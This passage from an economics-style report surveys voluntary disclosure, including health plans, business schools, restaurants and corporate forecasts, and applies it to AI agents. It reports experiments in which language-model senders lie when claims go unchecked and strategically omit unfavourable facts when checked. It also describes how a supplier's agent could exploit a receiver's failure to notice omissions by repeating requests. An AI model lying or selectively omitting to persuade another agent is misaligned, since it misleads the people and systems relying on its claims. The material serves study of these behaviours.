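A second study of the same industry, *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002), tracked which plans stopped publishing their scores. Of the 329 HMOs that published scores in 1997, 161 (49 percent) stopped the following year. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23 percent) stopped the following year. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third of scores as for those in the highest third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second.

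Members could no longer see how widely the plans differed. In the 1997 group, the best third of plans had fully immunized an average of 75 percent of their 13-year-olds, compared with 32 percent for the worst third.

Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still sent their scores to NCQA. These plans had already paid to collect the data, so cost can't explain why they withheld it from the public. McCormick and colleagues think the plans feared another low score and that withholding scores carried little stigma. Employers chose plans mainly on price, patients seldom used the scores, and a plan that refused publication could still be accredited. Again, the most plausible cause is that buyers don't penalize silence, whether from trust or lack of interest.

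Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, proposed another reason plans might not publish their scores. Excellent scores may attract people who expect to be ill and so cost more to insure. Jung found that unraveling was important in this market but incomplete. Fear of attracting sick members could explain why some good plans never published, but it doesn't explain the withdrawals well, because the plans that withdrew mostly had bad scores.

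### Strong sellers that stay silent

In the health-plan data, the plans that stayed silent were mostly of lower quality, but in some markets the very best sellers stay silent too. Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To explained in 2002 how this can be rational and called it countersignaling. A strong sender withholds good evidence to show that it doesn't need to disclose it. This works only if the receiver will also learn something about the sender from another source.

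Suppose a supplier's agent is excellent, decent or unsafe, and that giving it access is worth 10, 6 or 0 respectively. Only excellent and decent agents hold a signed pass from the laboratory. After the supplier decides whether to attach its pass, the purchasing agent asks one of the supplier's earlier customers for a reference. Excellent agents always get a good reference, unsafe agents always get a bad one, and decent agents get a good one half the time.

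Now suppose the purchasing agent expects only decent suppliers to attach the pass. It then gives 6 to any supplier that attaches it, 10 to a silent supplier with a good reference, and 0 to a silent supplier with a bad reference.

| Supplier's agent | Attaches the pass | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 6 | 10 |
| Decent | 6 | 5 on average |
| Unsafe | not possible | 0 |

Excellent suppliers prefer to stay silent and decent ones prefer to attach the pass. This is what the purchasing agent expected, so it is an equilibrium, and in it the pass signals that a supplier is merely decent. In another equilibrium, excellent suppliers also attach the pass, so the theory allows countersignaling but does not guarantee it.

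The pattern depends on the test being too coarse to separate excellent suppliers from decent ones, and on references being reliable. If decent suppliers got a good reference more than 60 percent of the time, they would stay silent too. If unsafe suppliers got one a fifth of the time, and were as numerous as excellent suppliers, one in six of the silent suppliers with good references would be unsafe. Excellent suppliers would still stay silent, because they would still get more than 6.

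Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, found this kind of pattern among American business schools. In spring 2012, they visited the main web pages of 240 schools and noted which rankings each one mentioned. They also looked for two marks of approval that don't put schools in order: a place on the Princeton Review's list of about 300 top schools, and accreditation by the AACSB, an association of business schools. Their regressions imply these shares:

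| Rank in *U.S. News & World Report* | Mentioned any ranking | Mentioned the Princeton Review list | Mentioned AACSB accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 9% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 30% | 78% |

Below the top 25, the first column looks like partial unraveling, since disclosure falls as rank gets worse. At the top, the pattern reverses. Applicants already know that a famous school is good, so the school has little to gain from showing a ranking and may look anxious if it does. Schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to mention a ranking, by about 3 percentage points for each doubling in the number of articles about them.

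Cost can't explain the top schools' silence about their rankings, because adding a line to a web page costs almost nothing. Rankings also matter to these schools, since earlier research found that a place on the first page of the *U.S. News* list brings more applications. The results fit countersignaling, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the best schools see no need to repeat what everyone knows.

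The two unordered marks are examples of vague evidence. A school ranked 200th gets the same AACSB logo as the school ranked first, so weak schools display it and strong ones don't. Schools also cherry-picked rankings. Luca and Smith counted 38 rankings from six publishers, and the five that ranked schools overall put 15 different schools in their top tens. Among schools that mentioned rankings, 72 percent left out details that would have made them look worse. Some wrote "top 20" when they were exactly 20th, or called themselves top-ranked without adding that the ranking covered only one region. Every ranking was public, but applicants would have had to look it up.

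Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide the most detailed evidence of countersignaling. Since October 2011, inspectors have asked the manager before each inspection whether the restaurant wants a letter grade. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade online, whatever it turns out to be. If not, the website shows "not participating". The county also lists every restaurant's violations online, along with the rules for converting them into a grade, so readers can work out an unposted grade with an extra click and some arithmetic.

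*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about 65,000 restaurant inspections up to March 2013. Managers agreed to a grade in only 58 percent of them. The rate was 66 percent for restaurants that earned an A, 49 percent for those that earned a B, and 30 percent for those that earned a C or a D. Rates should fall with quality in this way if disclosure has some drawback, but 49 percent of the restaurants that declined a grade would have received an A. Managers had to decide before the inspection, but most could predict their result, since 73 percent of restaurants with an A earned another at the next inspection.

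Among A restaurants, however, the cleaner ones were less likely to disclose. At their latest inspection, 60 percent of those with no violations had agreed to a grade, compared with 67 percent of those with one to three minor violations. Those with better consumer reviews on Yelp and better past inspections were also less likely to disclose. Among B restaurants, the cleaner ones disclosed more, as the standard theory predicts.

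Bederson and colleagues consider several other explanations for the reversal. Fear of a bad surprise doesn't explain the silence, because the silent A restaurants had steadier records than those that disclosed. Customers' existing knowledge of the cleanest restaurants would explain it only if customers knew much less about restaurants with one or two minor violations, and it is unclear why they would. They conclude that the best A restaurants use silence as a countersignal, while weaker A restaurants and better B restaurants disclose to stand out from those below them.

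The reversal is real but small, at 7 percentage points, while more than 40 percent of inspections led to no grade at all. Countersignaling can't explain why a third of A restaurants with minor violations did not disclose their grades. Bederson and colleagues mention more ordinary obstacles: the manager may be away when the inspector arrives, or may choose the default answer, which is no. Such small obstacles can prevent disclosure when the reward is also small. Local newspapers wrote about the grades only when the county introduced them, and few diners may have checked the website. An AI agent could attach a stored credential automatically, so these obstacles should matter less among agents, unless developers ship them with disclosure turned off.

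In both markets, buyers could find the missing evidence elsewhere, so the strong sellers risked little by staying silent. Silence is riskier for a supplier in its first contact with a manufacturer, because a purchasing agent with no reviews, references or public scores to consult can't tell whether the supplier is silent because it is confident or because it is unsafe.

### Sellers who misjudge their evidence or have none

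The countersignaling account assumes that silent sellers know how disclosure would affect them, but college applicants often don't. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), researchers at Dartmouth College, studied applications from the years when the college let applicants decide whether to submit their test scores. Many applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds withheld scores that would have raised their chances of admission. Admissions officers compare a score with what is usual at the applicant's school, so a score below the average for admitted students can still be impressive. The applicants seem to have assumed that such a score would count against them.

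Here the senders misjudged the receiver. A small developer could make the same mistake by withholding its agent's score of 85 because the largest companies advertise scores of 95, even though the purchasing agent would have accepted 80. This mistake also affects how a receiver should interpret silence, since a silent group that includes such senders is better than a fully skeptical receiver would assume. A manufacturer could prevent most of these mistakes by publishing the score it requires.

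Home sellers may not have any evidence to disclose. Austin, Texas, requires sellers of many older homes to give buyers a certified energy audit. *Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets* (Myers, Puller and West, 2022) compared these homes with similar ones nearby that the rule didn't cover. Under the rule, prices reflected energy efficiency more closely, and people invested more in saving energy. The paper also found evidence that sellers had been as poorly informed as buyers. Few had paid for an audit beforehand, so unraveling could have revealed little.

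Another problem is that buyers may read too little into missing information. Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020), in *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure*, studied the switch from optional to compulsory energy figures in German house advertisements. Asking prices fell for houses whose owners would otherwise have left the figure out. If buyers had already drawn the right conclusion from a missing figure, those prices should have stayed the same on average, so the fall suggests that buyers had been too trusting.

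When a house has no energy figure, an outsider can't tell why. In Austin, usually nobody had measured the house, while in Germany the owner had more often chosen not to disclose the figure.

### The market for AI agents

Makers of AI agents, like makers of older products, can choose what to reveal about quality. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They searched public sources for 45 items of information about each agent, eight of them about safety.

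The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. In total, 135 of the 240 safety items were missing. According to the index's *Further Details* page, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

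These counts can't establish how many developers are hiding something. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they could confirm that something didn't exist. "None found" therefore covers very different developers:

- one that tested its agent and disliked the results;
- one that tested it, got good results and never published them;
- one that shows its results privately to customers who ask;
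- one that relies on the safety tests of the company that made the underlying model;
- one that never ran a test.

The fourth kind may be common. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the Index records only evidence about the agent, not its model. Tests of the model are a poor substitute for tests of the agent, but a developer that relies on them isn't concealing a bad result. Staufer and colleagues also gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23 percent responded, with substantive comments on just four agents.

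The University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, but a developer can only withhold evidence that it has. The counts would be the same whether developers had tested all 30 agents or only the five with published results. As the earlier coverage calculation showed, a purchasing agent's best response to silence depends on which is closer to the truth.

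The health-plan study could separate the two cases because NCQA received scores from plans that refused to publish them. No comparable body collects test results for AI agents. Developers occasionally reveal that a test exists. HubSpot, a business software company, discloses that the security firm PacketLabs tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it gives neither the method nor the results. Withholding these details isn't clear evidence of a bad result, since a full report could show attackers where to look.

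Disclosure by AI companies shows some signs of partial unraveling. Staufer and colleagues found all eight safety items for Claude Code but only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus, and the largest AI companies reported the most overall. Countersignaling doesn't fit this pattern, because the best-known developers disclosed the most, unlike the best-known business schools. But large companies also have more staff to run tests, so they may disclose more because they have more evidence, not because they are more willing to share it.

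Disclosure also seems to depend on what buyers ask for. Safety information was missing most often for agents sold to businesses, at 66 percent of items, compared with 44 percent for chat agents. Yet developers documented some compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. One such standard is SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and corporate buyers routinely ask for such reports. These buyers may also receive safety results privately, as large employers could from HMOs, in which case they know more than public disclosures suggest. Capability results were also more common than safety results, and developers reported benchmark scores for nine agents.

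When developers do publish safety claims, outsiders often can't check them. In a 2026 audit, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 AI model developers. An outsider could validate only 21 percent of the claims, about 13, using only the information released with each one. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the setting in which the developer had run it.

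The audit was a proof of concept on a small sample, so 21 percent is not an estimate for the whole industry. A claim that fails the check may still be true, but a claim that nobody can check can't set off unraveling. A laboratory's signature would not supply the missing description of the test.

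## Do companies withhold bad news from investors?

The managers of a publicly traded company often know how its year is going long before they have to report it. In the US, such a company must publish audited accounts at fixed dates, but its managers can usually choose whether to forecast earnings in the meantime. If they expect a poor year, they may prefer to say nothing.

Optional disclosure should work better between companies and investors than in most markets. Some investors are professionals who lose money when they misread silence, and the share price reflects their conclusions. Managers who knowingly make false statements risk lawsuits and fines. Even if managers made no forecast, the accounts eventually show how the year turned out, so researchers can partly infer what silent managers probably knew.

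Most of the evidence suggests that managers hold back some bad news. Estimates of how much vary widely, and many managers publish bad news when the simplest models predict they will withhold it.

### What price reactions reveal

*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) looks for signs of delay in how share prices react to announcements. Suppose a company gets one piece of news a month, equally likely to raise or lower the value of a share by $1. If managers announce all news immediately, good and bad announcements move the price by the same amount. If they announce good news immediately but hold bad news until they have three pieces, each good announcement raises the price by $1 and each bad one lowers it by $3. The difference is larger if good news leaks, because part of the rise then comes before the announcement.

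The data matched this prediction. Prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news, and Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The news consisted of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the article. The asymmetry shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving important information to selected investors first. This fits the explanation, since the rule made it harder to leak good news.

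However, the size of the asymmetry is a poor measure of the delay. If investors grow suspicious while managers stay silent and bid the price down, the price falls less when the news comes out. A large fall can also occur without any delay. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) model managers with a long-term stake in their company, who disclose only extremely good and extremely bad news. Prices in their model also react more strongly to bad news, even though the managers volunteer the worst of it.

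Forecasts have also become harder to study. Managers now usually issue them together with an earnings announcement, so the stock price reacts to both at once. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2013), in *Bundled forecasts in empirical accounting research*, found material errors in the usual measure of how much news such a forecast contains.

### Other signs of withheld news

*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* infers delay from news that managers eventually released. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018) looks for news they may still have been hiding by studying short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. It treats unusually heavy short selling as a sign that managers privately know of bad news. Companies with heavy short selling announced less bad news, when they should have announced more if managers disclosed it freely. Managers tended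 to withhold less where companies faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and more where they had more reason to support the share price.

This evidence is only as reliable as the short sellers' information. They may be wrong about a company, or they may bet against it because its managers are disclosing less, in which case the reduced disclosure partly causes the short selling.

Managers may also wait for other bad news before releasing their own. *Peter DeMarzo* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012) describes research on why many companies release bad news after a market shock, such as the crash of 2008, while good economic news doesn't prompt a similar release of good news. This fits Jung and Kwon's point that once investors fear something worse, managers release bad news they had withheld.

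When bad news affects a whole industry, one company's disclosure reveals it for all, so hiding it requires every company to stay silent. A study by Rogers, Schrand and Zechman found only 11 to 18 likely cases of this among 735 combinations of industry and year, according to Outlook Business' *Mum is the word*. Sales growth was lower and write-offs were larger within two years of some of these episodes, which suggests that the companies had something to hide. The low count is mildly reassuring that suppliers whose agents all share a flaw would rarely all hide it, but there may be cases that researchers failed to detect.

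### Why a first forecast makes silence harder

Newer data suggest that many companies no longer delay bad news. In *Once Is Not Enough*, Tang, Yao and Zarowin (2015) studied 37,150 annual earnings forecasts for 1996 to 2011. Managers updated only 10 percent of their annual forecasts during the year in 1996, but nearly 90 percent after 2006. In that later period, more than half of the companies that made annual forecasts updated them every quarter.

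Tang and colleagues measured how quickly news got out by tracking how much of the year's total change in analysts' forecasts had happened by each point in the year. Companies that updated every quarter got bad news out sooner, and good news later, than companies that never updated. The companies that never updated released good and bad news at about the same pace.

Once a manager has published a forecast, investors assume the manager is informed, so they take a missing update as bad news. Many managers seem to update partly to avoid giving that impression. About a quarter of all updates repeated the previous forecast, with the same midpoint and range.

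Managers also know that a first disclosure creates expectations. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004). The executives said they disclose voluntarily to reduce the risk investors see in their shares, but try not to set a precedent that will be hard to maintain.

### Estimating the cost of disclosure

None of these studies measures how often managers withhold news or what disclosure costs them. Economists estimate such unobserved quantities with structural models. They model which forecasts managers would publish at a given cost of disclosure, then find the cost that best explains the forecasts managers did publish.

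Cheynel and Liu (2016), in *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, need only three figures for each company: how often it makes a forecast (p), its average forecast (e), and its lowest forecast (τ). They measure each forecast as a surprise, meaning its difference from what analysts expected. Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, set out the reasoning:

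1. Analysts are right on average, so all surprises, published or not, average zero. The average surprise in silent periods is therefore −e × p/(1 − p).
2. A manager with the lowest surprise worth publishing does equally well either way. So τ minus the cost c equals the average surprise in silent periods.
3. Therefore c = τ + e × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a company makes a forecast in 40 percent of periods. Its forecasts average 60 cents a share above what analysts expected, and the lowest is 10 cents below. If surprises average zero across all periods, the average surprise in its silent periods must be −40 cents. Its managers would publish a surprise of −10 cents but nothing worse, so disclosure must cost them the difference, 30 cents a share.

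The formula doesn't require any particular spread of good and bad news. If managers stay silent only because investors can't tell whether the managers know anything, the lowest forecast equals the average surprise in silent periods, so the formula gives a cost of zero. But the estimate depends heavily on that lowest forecast. If the company had once published a surprise of −50 cents, the estimated cost would fall to about −10 cents, which would mean its managers gained by disclosing.

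*A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs* (Liu-Watts 2016), an early draft, found a positive disclosure cost for about two in ten of the companies that had made at least one forecast. For the median company in that group, the cost was about 2 percent of the previous year's assets, or $20 million for a company with $1 billion in assets, which is far more than it costs to publish a forecast. The draft found some evidence that the cost reflects information competitors could use, and the later version found higher costs where competition was stronger. A supplier that fears revealing its agent's weaknesses faces a similar cost, even though attaching a credential is almost free.

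### Estimating how often managers hide what they know

The share of silent periods doesn't show how often managers withhold information. If a company is silent 60 percent of the time, its managers must have had something to disclose at least 40 percent of the time, and possibly much more often. The counts in the AI Agent Index don't show how often information is withheld either.

In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) use the order of disclosures to help distinguish managers who are withholding information from those who have none. They assume that a manager who has private information one year is likely to have it the next year too, so silence soon after a forecast is more suspicious than silence after years without one. They also use the number of very bad forecasts to gauge how much motives other than the share price matter, because managers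 who cared only about the share price would publish none.

They estimate that managers face an obstacle to disclosure, such as having no information, 35 percent of the time. When managers do have information, they withhold it 17 percent of the time. Out of 100 company-years, this implies:

| Situation | Company-years |
|---|---|
| Managers have information and publish a forecast | 54 |
| Managers have information and withhold it | 11 |
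| Managers have no information or can't disclose it | 35 |

About 24 percent of silent managers are therefore hiding something. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, 37 percent of informed senders would stay silent at this level of coverage, so managers withhold about half as much as that simple model predicts. The 2020 study also estimates that investors' skepticism about silence reduces strategic withholding by a third, and that the remaining withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3 percent.

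These numbers change considerably with the data and assumptions. An earlier conference version by Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic used quarterly forecasts and gave wide ranges. In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) assumed that managers care about future share prices as well as the current one.

| Model | Managers have information | Withheld when they have it | Added uncertainty for investors |
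|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, quarterly forecasts | 54–70% | 4–21% | – |
| Bertomeu and colleagues (2020) | 65% | 17% | 3% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues (2022) | about 50% | about 40% | just under 8% |

(The 2022 abstract says that firms conceal information "about 40% of the time", which presumably means the time when they have it.)

Managers in the 2022 model disclose less when they care about future prices. A manager who discloses today shows investors that he is informed, so they will be more suspicious if he is silent next year. To avoid this, he withholds some news that he would publish if he cared only about today's price. The executives who told Graham and colleagues that they avoid setting precedents described much the same concern.

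All of these models assume that investors judge silent companies correctly on average. They therefore can't be used to test for the main failure seen in laboratory experiments, where receivers trusted silent senders too much. If real investors made that mistake, the estimates would attribute some of the resulting silence to other causes.

### Why managers publish so much bad news

In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), Bertomeu and colleagues returned to the 2020 study's forecast data, using 19,060 company-years. The simplest models, in which managers either lack information or face one fixed cost, predict that no manager publishes a forecast below some cutoff. But managers published forecasts both far below and far above analysts' expectations, and the average forecast was only 0.21 standard deviations above them.

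Good news made managers only slightly more likely to issue a forecast. They issued one an estimated 34 percent of the time when earnings later matched analysts' expectations, 38 percent when earnings were one standard deviation above expectations, and 30 percent when earnings were one standard deviation below. Actual earnings are a rough guide to what managers knew beforehand, so their private information probably had a somewhat stronger effect.

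The 2026 model can explain the bad forecasts because it allows a manager's private disclosure cost to be negative, meaning that disclosure brings a benefit, such as deterring a competitor. The average cost is 1.77 standard deviations of earnings, but costs vary so much that about a third are negative. Managers with a negative cost may publish even quite bad news. Because so much silence has little to do with bad news, investors who judged silence correctly would mark a silent company down by only 0.11 standard deviations.

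This changes the explanation for silence but doesn't provide a new estimate of how often informed managers hide bad news. The cost figures also depend on the assumption that costs are unrelated to the news. If companies with better news have more to lose by revealing it, very different costs can fit the same data, including a negative average cost.

### Funds that advertise their winners

Fund companies can mislead investors without hiding anything. As Farina and colleagues note, Koehler and Mercer found in 2009 that mutual-fund companies selectively promote their better-performing funds. Suppose a company runs 20 equally good funds whose yearly returns differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In a typical year, the best fund beats the average by about 9 points. The advertised return is true, but investors can't judge the fund manager's skill from it.

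A careful investor can look up the other 19 funds because US mutual funds have to publish their returns. The manufacturer's purchasing agent has no list of the tests a supplier left out. Even a complete list may not be enough, since the students in Farina and colleagues' experiment knew how many balls the sender held and still overrated the ones they saw.

### How AI agents differ from companies

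Repeated dealings could make silence as revealing among AI agents as it is among companies that forecast every quarter. A supplier that showed a result last quarter very probably has one this quarter, so the purchasing agent should treat its silence as it would in a market where laboratories have tested nearly every agent. But an operator can escape its agent's history by registering a new identity for about a dollar, which a company can't easily do. Suppliers may also withhold a first disclosure to avoid setting a precedent.

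In a stock market, expert receivers protect others through the share price. If some investors recognize that a company's silence hides bad news and sell its shares, the price falls for everyone, including investors who suspected nothing. Purchasing agents don't get this protection, because each makes its own access decision and one manufacturer's skepticism doesn't lower the access that another grants. Even experts can be slow to recognize bias in what managers tell them. Campbell reports in *Do managers bias their forecasts of future earnings* that managers issue overly optimistic forecasts to offset bad current earnings, and that investors don't fully recognize the bias at first.

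A signed test result is better evidence than a forecast in that the supplier can't slant it. But suppliers face a weaker threat of punishment for withholding results. The short-selling study found that companies withheld less bad news where lawsuits were more likely, but a supplier that doesn't disclose a failed test may have broken no rule.

The largest difference is that companies must eventually publish audited accounts, which show investors what managers withheld. In laboratory experiments, this kind of feedback nearly eliminated receivers' misplaced trust in senders who stayed silent. A manager can usually hide a bad year for a few months at most, while a supplier can keep a failed test secret for as long as its agent is in use.

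## How do language-model agents handle optional evidence?

The receivers in the laboratory and the stock market were people, but the manufacturer's purchasing agent runs on a language model. When a supplier's agent shows no test result, the model has to detect the omission, infer the reason for it, and adjust its decision.

No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents signed safety results, let them choose whether to show these to each other, and observed whether disclosure unravels. Existing studies cover parts of the problem, and nearly all used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

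### A game of claims and checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) came closest, with a game called MixTalk in which one language model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver. The sender knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. In one scenario, the sender represents a job applicant and the receiver screens applications. In the others, they are a patient and an insurer, or the seller and buyer of a used car. The receiver can check half of the attributes, such as an applicant's coding score, but not the other half, such as teamwork.

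1. The sender decides which attributes to make claims about and what values to claim. It may lie. Each claim has a cost, and the sender adds a short statement, such as a cover letter.
2. The receiver can pay to check a few attributes. Its budget is two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. Some checks are unreliable.
3. The receiver estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

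The receiver's score is its accuracy minus a penalty for its checks. The sender's goal is for the receiver to give accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing for persuasion and still loses points for making its claims.

The game had 30 variants, which combined two sizes, five sets of rules and three stories. Each of five models played each role against every model, including itself. Every pairing played 90 episodes, spread evenly over 15 variants, the number available at each size. The strengths in the table are Bradley–Terry ratings, which summarize how often a model outscored the others in the same role. The last two columns weight each attribute by its importance to the sender.

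| Model | Strength as sender | Strength as receiver | Information omitted, 12 attributes | Information omitted, 24 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 17% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 52% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 52% | 60% |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". That fits the four reasoning models, whose rankings in the two roles have a correlation of −0.8. But GPT-4.1 mini, the only non-reasoning model, came last in both roles, and including it brings the correlation to 0.1. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but the results do show that a manufacturer shouldn't choose a model for its purchasing agent based on the model's skill at selling.

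GPT-4.1 mini did badly as a receiver because it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model, though its estimates were about as accurate as theirs. As a sender, it was the only model that made almost no false claims.

### Less lying, more omission

To see how verification changes behavior, Mahmud and colleagues had a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver play two further versions of the game. In the cheap-talk version, the sender could make any claim without penalty, and the receiver couldn't check anything. In the fully verifiable version, the receiver learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

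With cheap talk, the sender lied much more about both kinds of attribute. With full verification, it largely stopped lying about checkable facts and instead left out the unfavorable ones. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full verification and least with cheap talk. Disclosure theory predicts this for a sender that can't lie, but the comparison used only one pair of models, and another sender might have reacted differently.

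In the main tournament, the two models that omitted the most evidence were also the two weakest senders. Their average payoffs were only slightly lower, though, at about 0.45 compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for the others, and Gemini's statements were also much less convincing than the other senders'. Receivers may therefore have penalized omission only a little.

### How receivers fill the gaps

MixTalk's pessimism score measures how receivers treat missing information. For each omitted attribute, it subtracts the receiver's estimate from the average value the receiver should expect before the game starts. The score is the sum of these differences, weighted by importance. A score of zero means the receiver treats omitted attributes as average.

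With 12 attributes, the five receivers scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24, Kimi scored −0.01, Gemini 0.00 and GPT-4.1 mini −0.02, so these three models treated missing information as if it meant nothing, even though senders left out at least half of the information. A receiver that assumed the worst about half of the information would score about 0.25, even if the attributes ran only from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5.

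This is partly because the receivers' prompt included instructions to estimate missing attributes from known correlations and any checks they had made, and otherwise to use the average. Assuming the worst would also have been wrong. Claims cost money, so a sender might omit a good value to save money, and it had no reason to hide a bad value when it wanted an accurate estimate. Some pessimism was probably warranted, but far less than assuming the worst.

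Across the three versions, GPT-5 mini was more pessimistic about omitted attributes when it could verify less. Unraveling requires the opposite, because a missing item should be the worst news when the sender could easily have proved a good value. The receiver seems to have become more suspicious in general when it couldn't check claims, rather than inferring why this sender had left out this item.

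Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve the Grok receiver by adding guidance to its prompt. They identified the best-scoring receiver in each episode and recorded how much these winners spent and how often they checked each attribute that a sender had made a claim about. They then gave Grok these statistics and a spending limit 25 percent above the winners' average.

With 24 attributes, Grok's average score rose by 6.5 percent because its checking costs fell by 18.7 percent, with no loss of accuracy. With 12, its score rose by only 0.8 percent. The guidance covered only attributes that senders had mentioned, so Grok couldn't have learned from it how to interpret omissions.

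### Noticing that something is missing

In MixTalk, the receiver has a complete list of attributes, so it can easily see which ones the sender left out. A purchasing agent may instead have to notice that a long message contains no data-leak result.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A simple program could do the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2, where 100 means naming every missing line and no others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, all three models tested this way scored at least 86.

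They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces, because a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to. The results of marking each gap with the words "missing line" support this explanation. The markers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without extended reasoning from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

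A credential that lists a hash for each hidden result contains this kind of marker, but a supplier that attaches one signed passing result and never mentions its other tests leaves none.

Newer AbsenceBench scores are scarce. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making evaluations reproducible, reports averages of 74.0 and 81.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 with two different prompts. The model was nearly perfect on poems and numbers but scored only 23 and 45, respectively, on software changes. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the original scores, because the team split the work into batches and reran some of them after a much worse first attempt. Current models may do much better, since AbsenceBench's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had only 2025 models at the top of its ranking in June 2026.

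However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the problem persists when a model has to recognize a missing fact instead of a missing line. The researchers asked language models to compare medical consultations with written notes about them. Each flawed note had a version without the flaw, and the test was whether the model rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.5. Across eight ways of setting up the task, models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

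Rewording the question, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not make models detect omissions reliably. Models did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The version that caught the most still found only 37 percent of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to machines.

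A purchasing agent has an easier task because an access policy can list the few results the agent needs. Based on the findings, it is probably better to ask the model "Does this message contain a signed data-leak result?" than "Is anything missing?"

A model that sometimes overlooks a missing result has the same effect as the mixture of trusting and skeptical receivers described earlier. If scores are evenly spread and the model overlooks a missing result 63 percent of the time, as in the best of the medical results, the lowest-scoring 39 percent of suppliers do better by not disclosing their scores.

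An AI supplier can also repeat a rejected request. If the purchasing agent overlooks the gap in the evidence 10 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 65 percent chance that it will overlook the gap at least once in ten requests. Most human buyers would become suspicious if they received the same request ten times, but an agent that keeps no record of past requests would not recognize the repetition.

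### Bare claims and attestations

*Security awareness in LLM agents* examined what models do with evidence that is present. Ten models each played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention. The instructions explained how a TEE can delete what the two agents disclose if they fail to make a deal. They then said one of the following:

- The agent was not in a TEE.
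- The agent was in a TEE, with no means of checking.
- The agent was in a TEE and had to check this with a tool, which reported a valid attestation.
- The agent was in a TEE and had to check this with a tool, which reported a failed one.

With ten inventions and five repetitions, this made 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the secret detail each reply disclosed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

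| Model | No protection claimed | Bare claim | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
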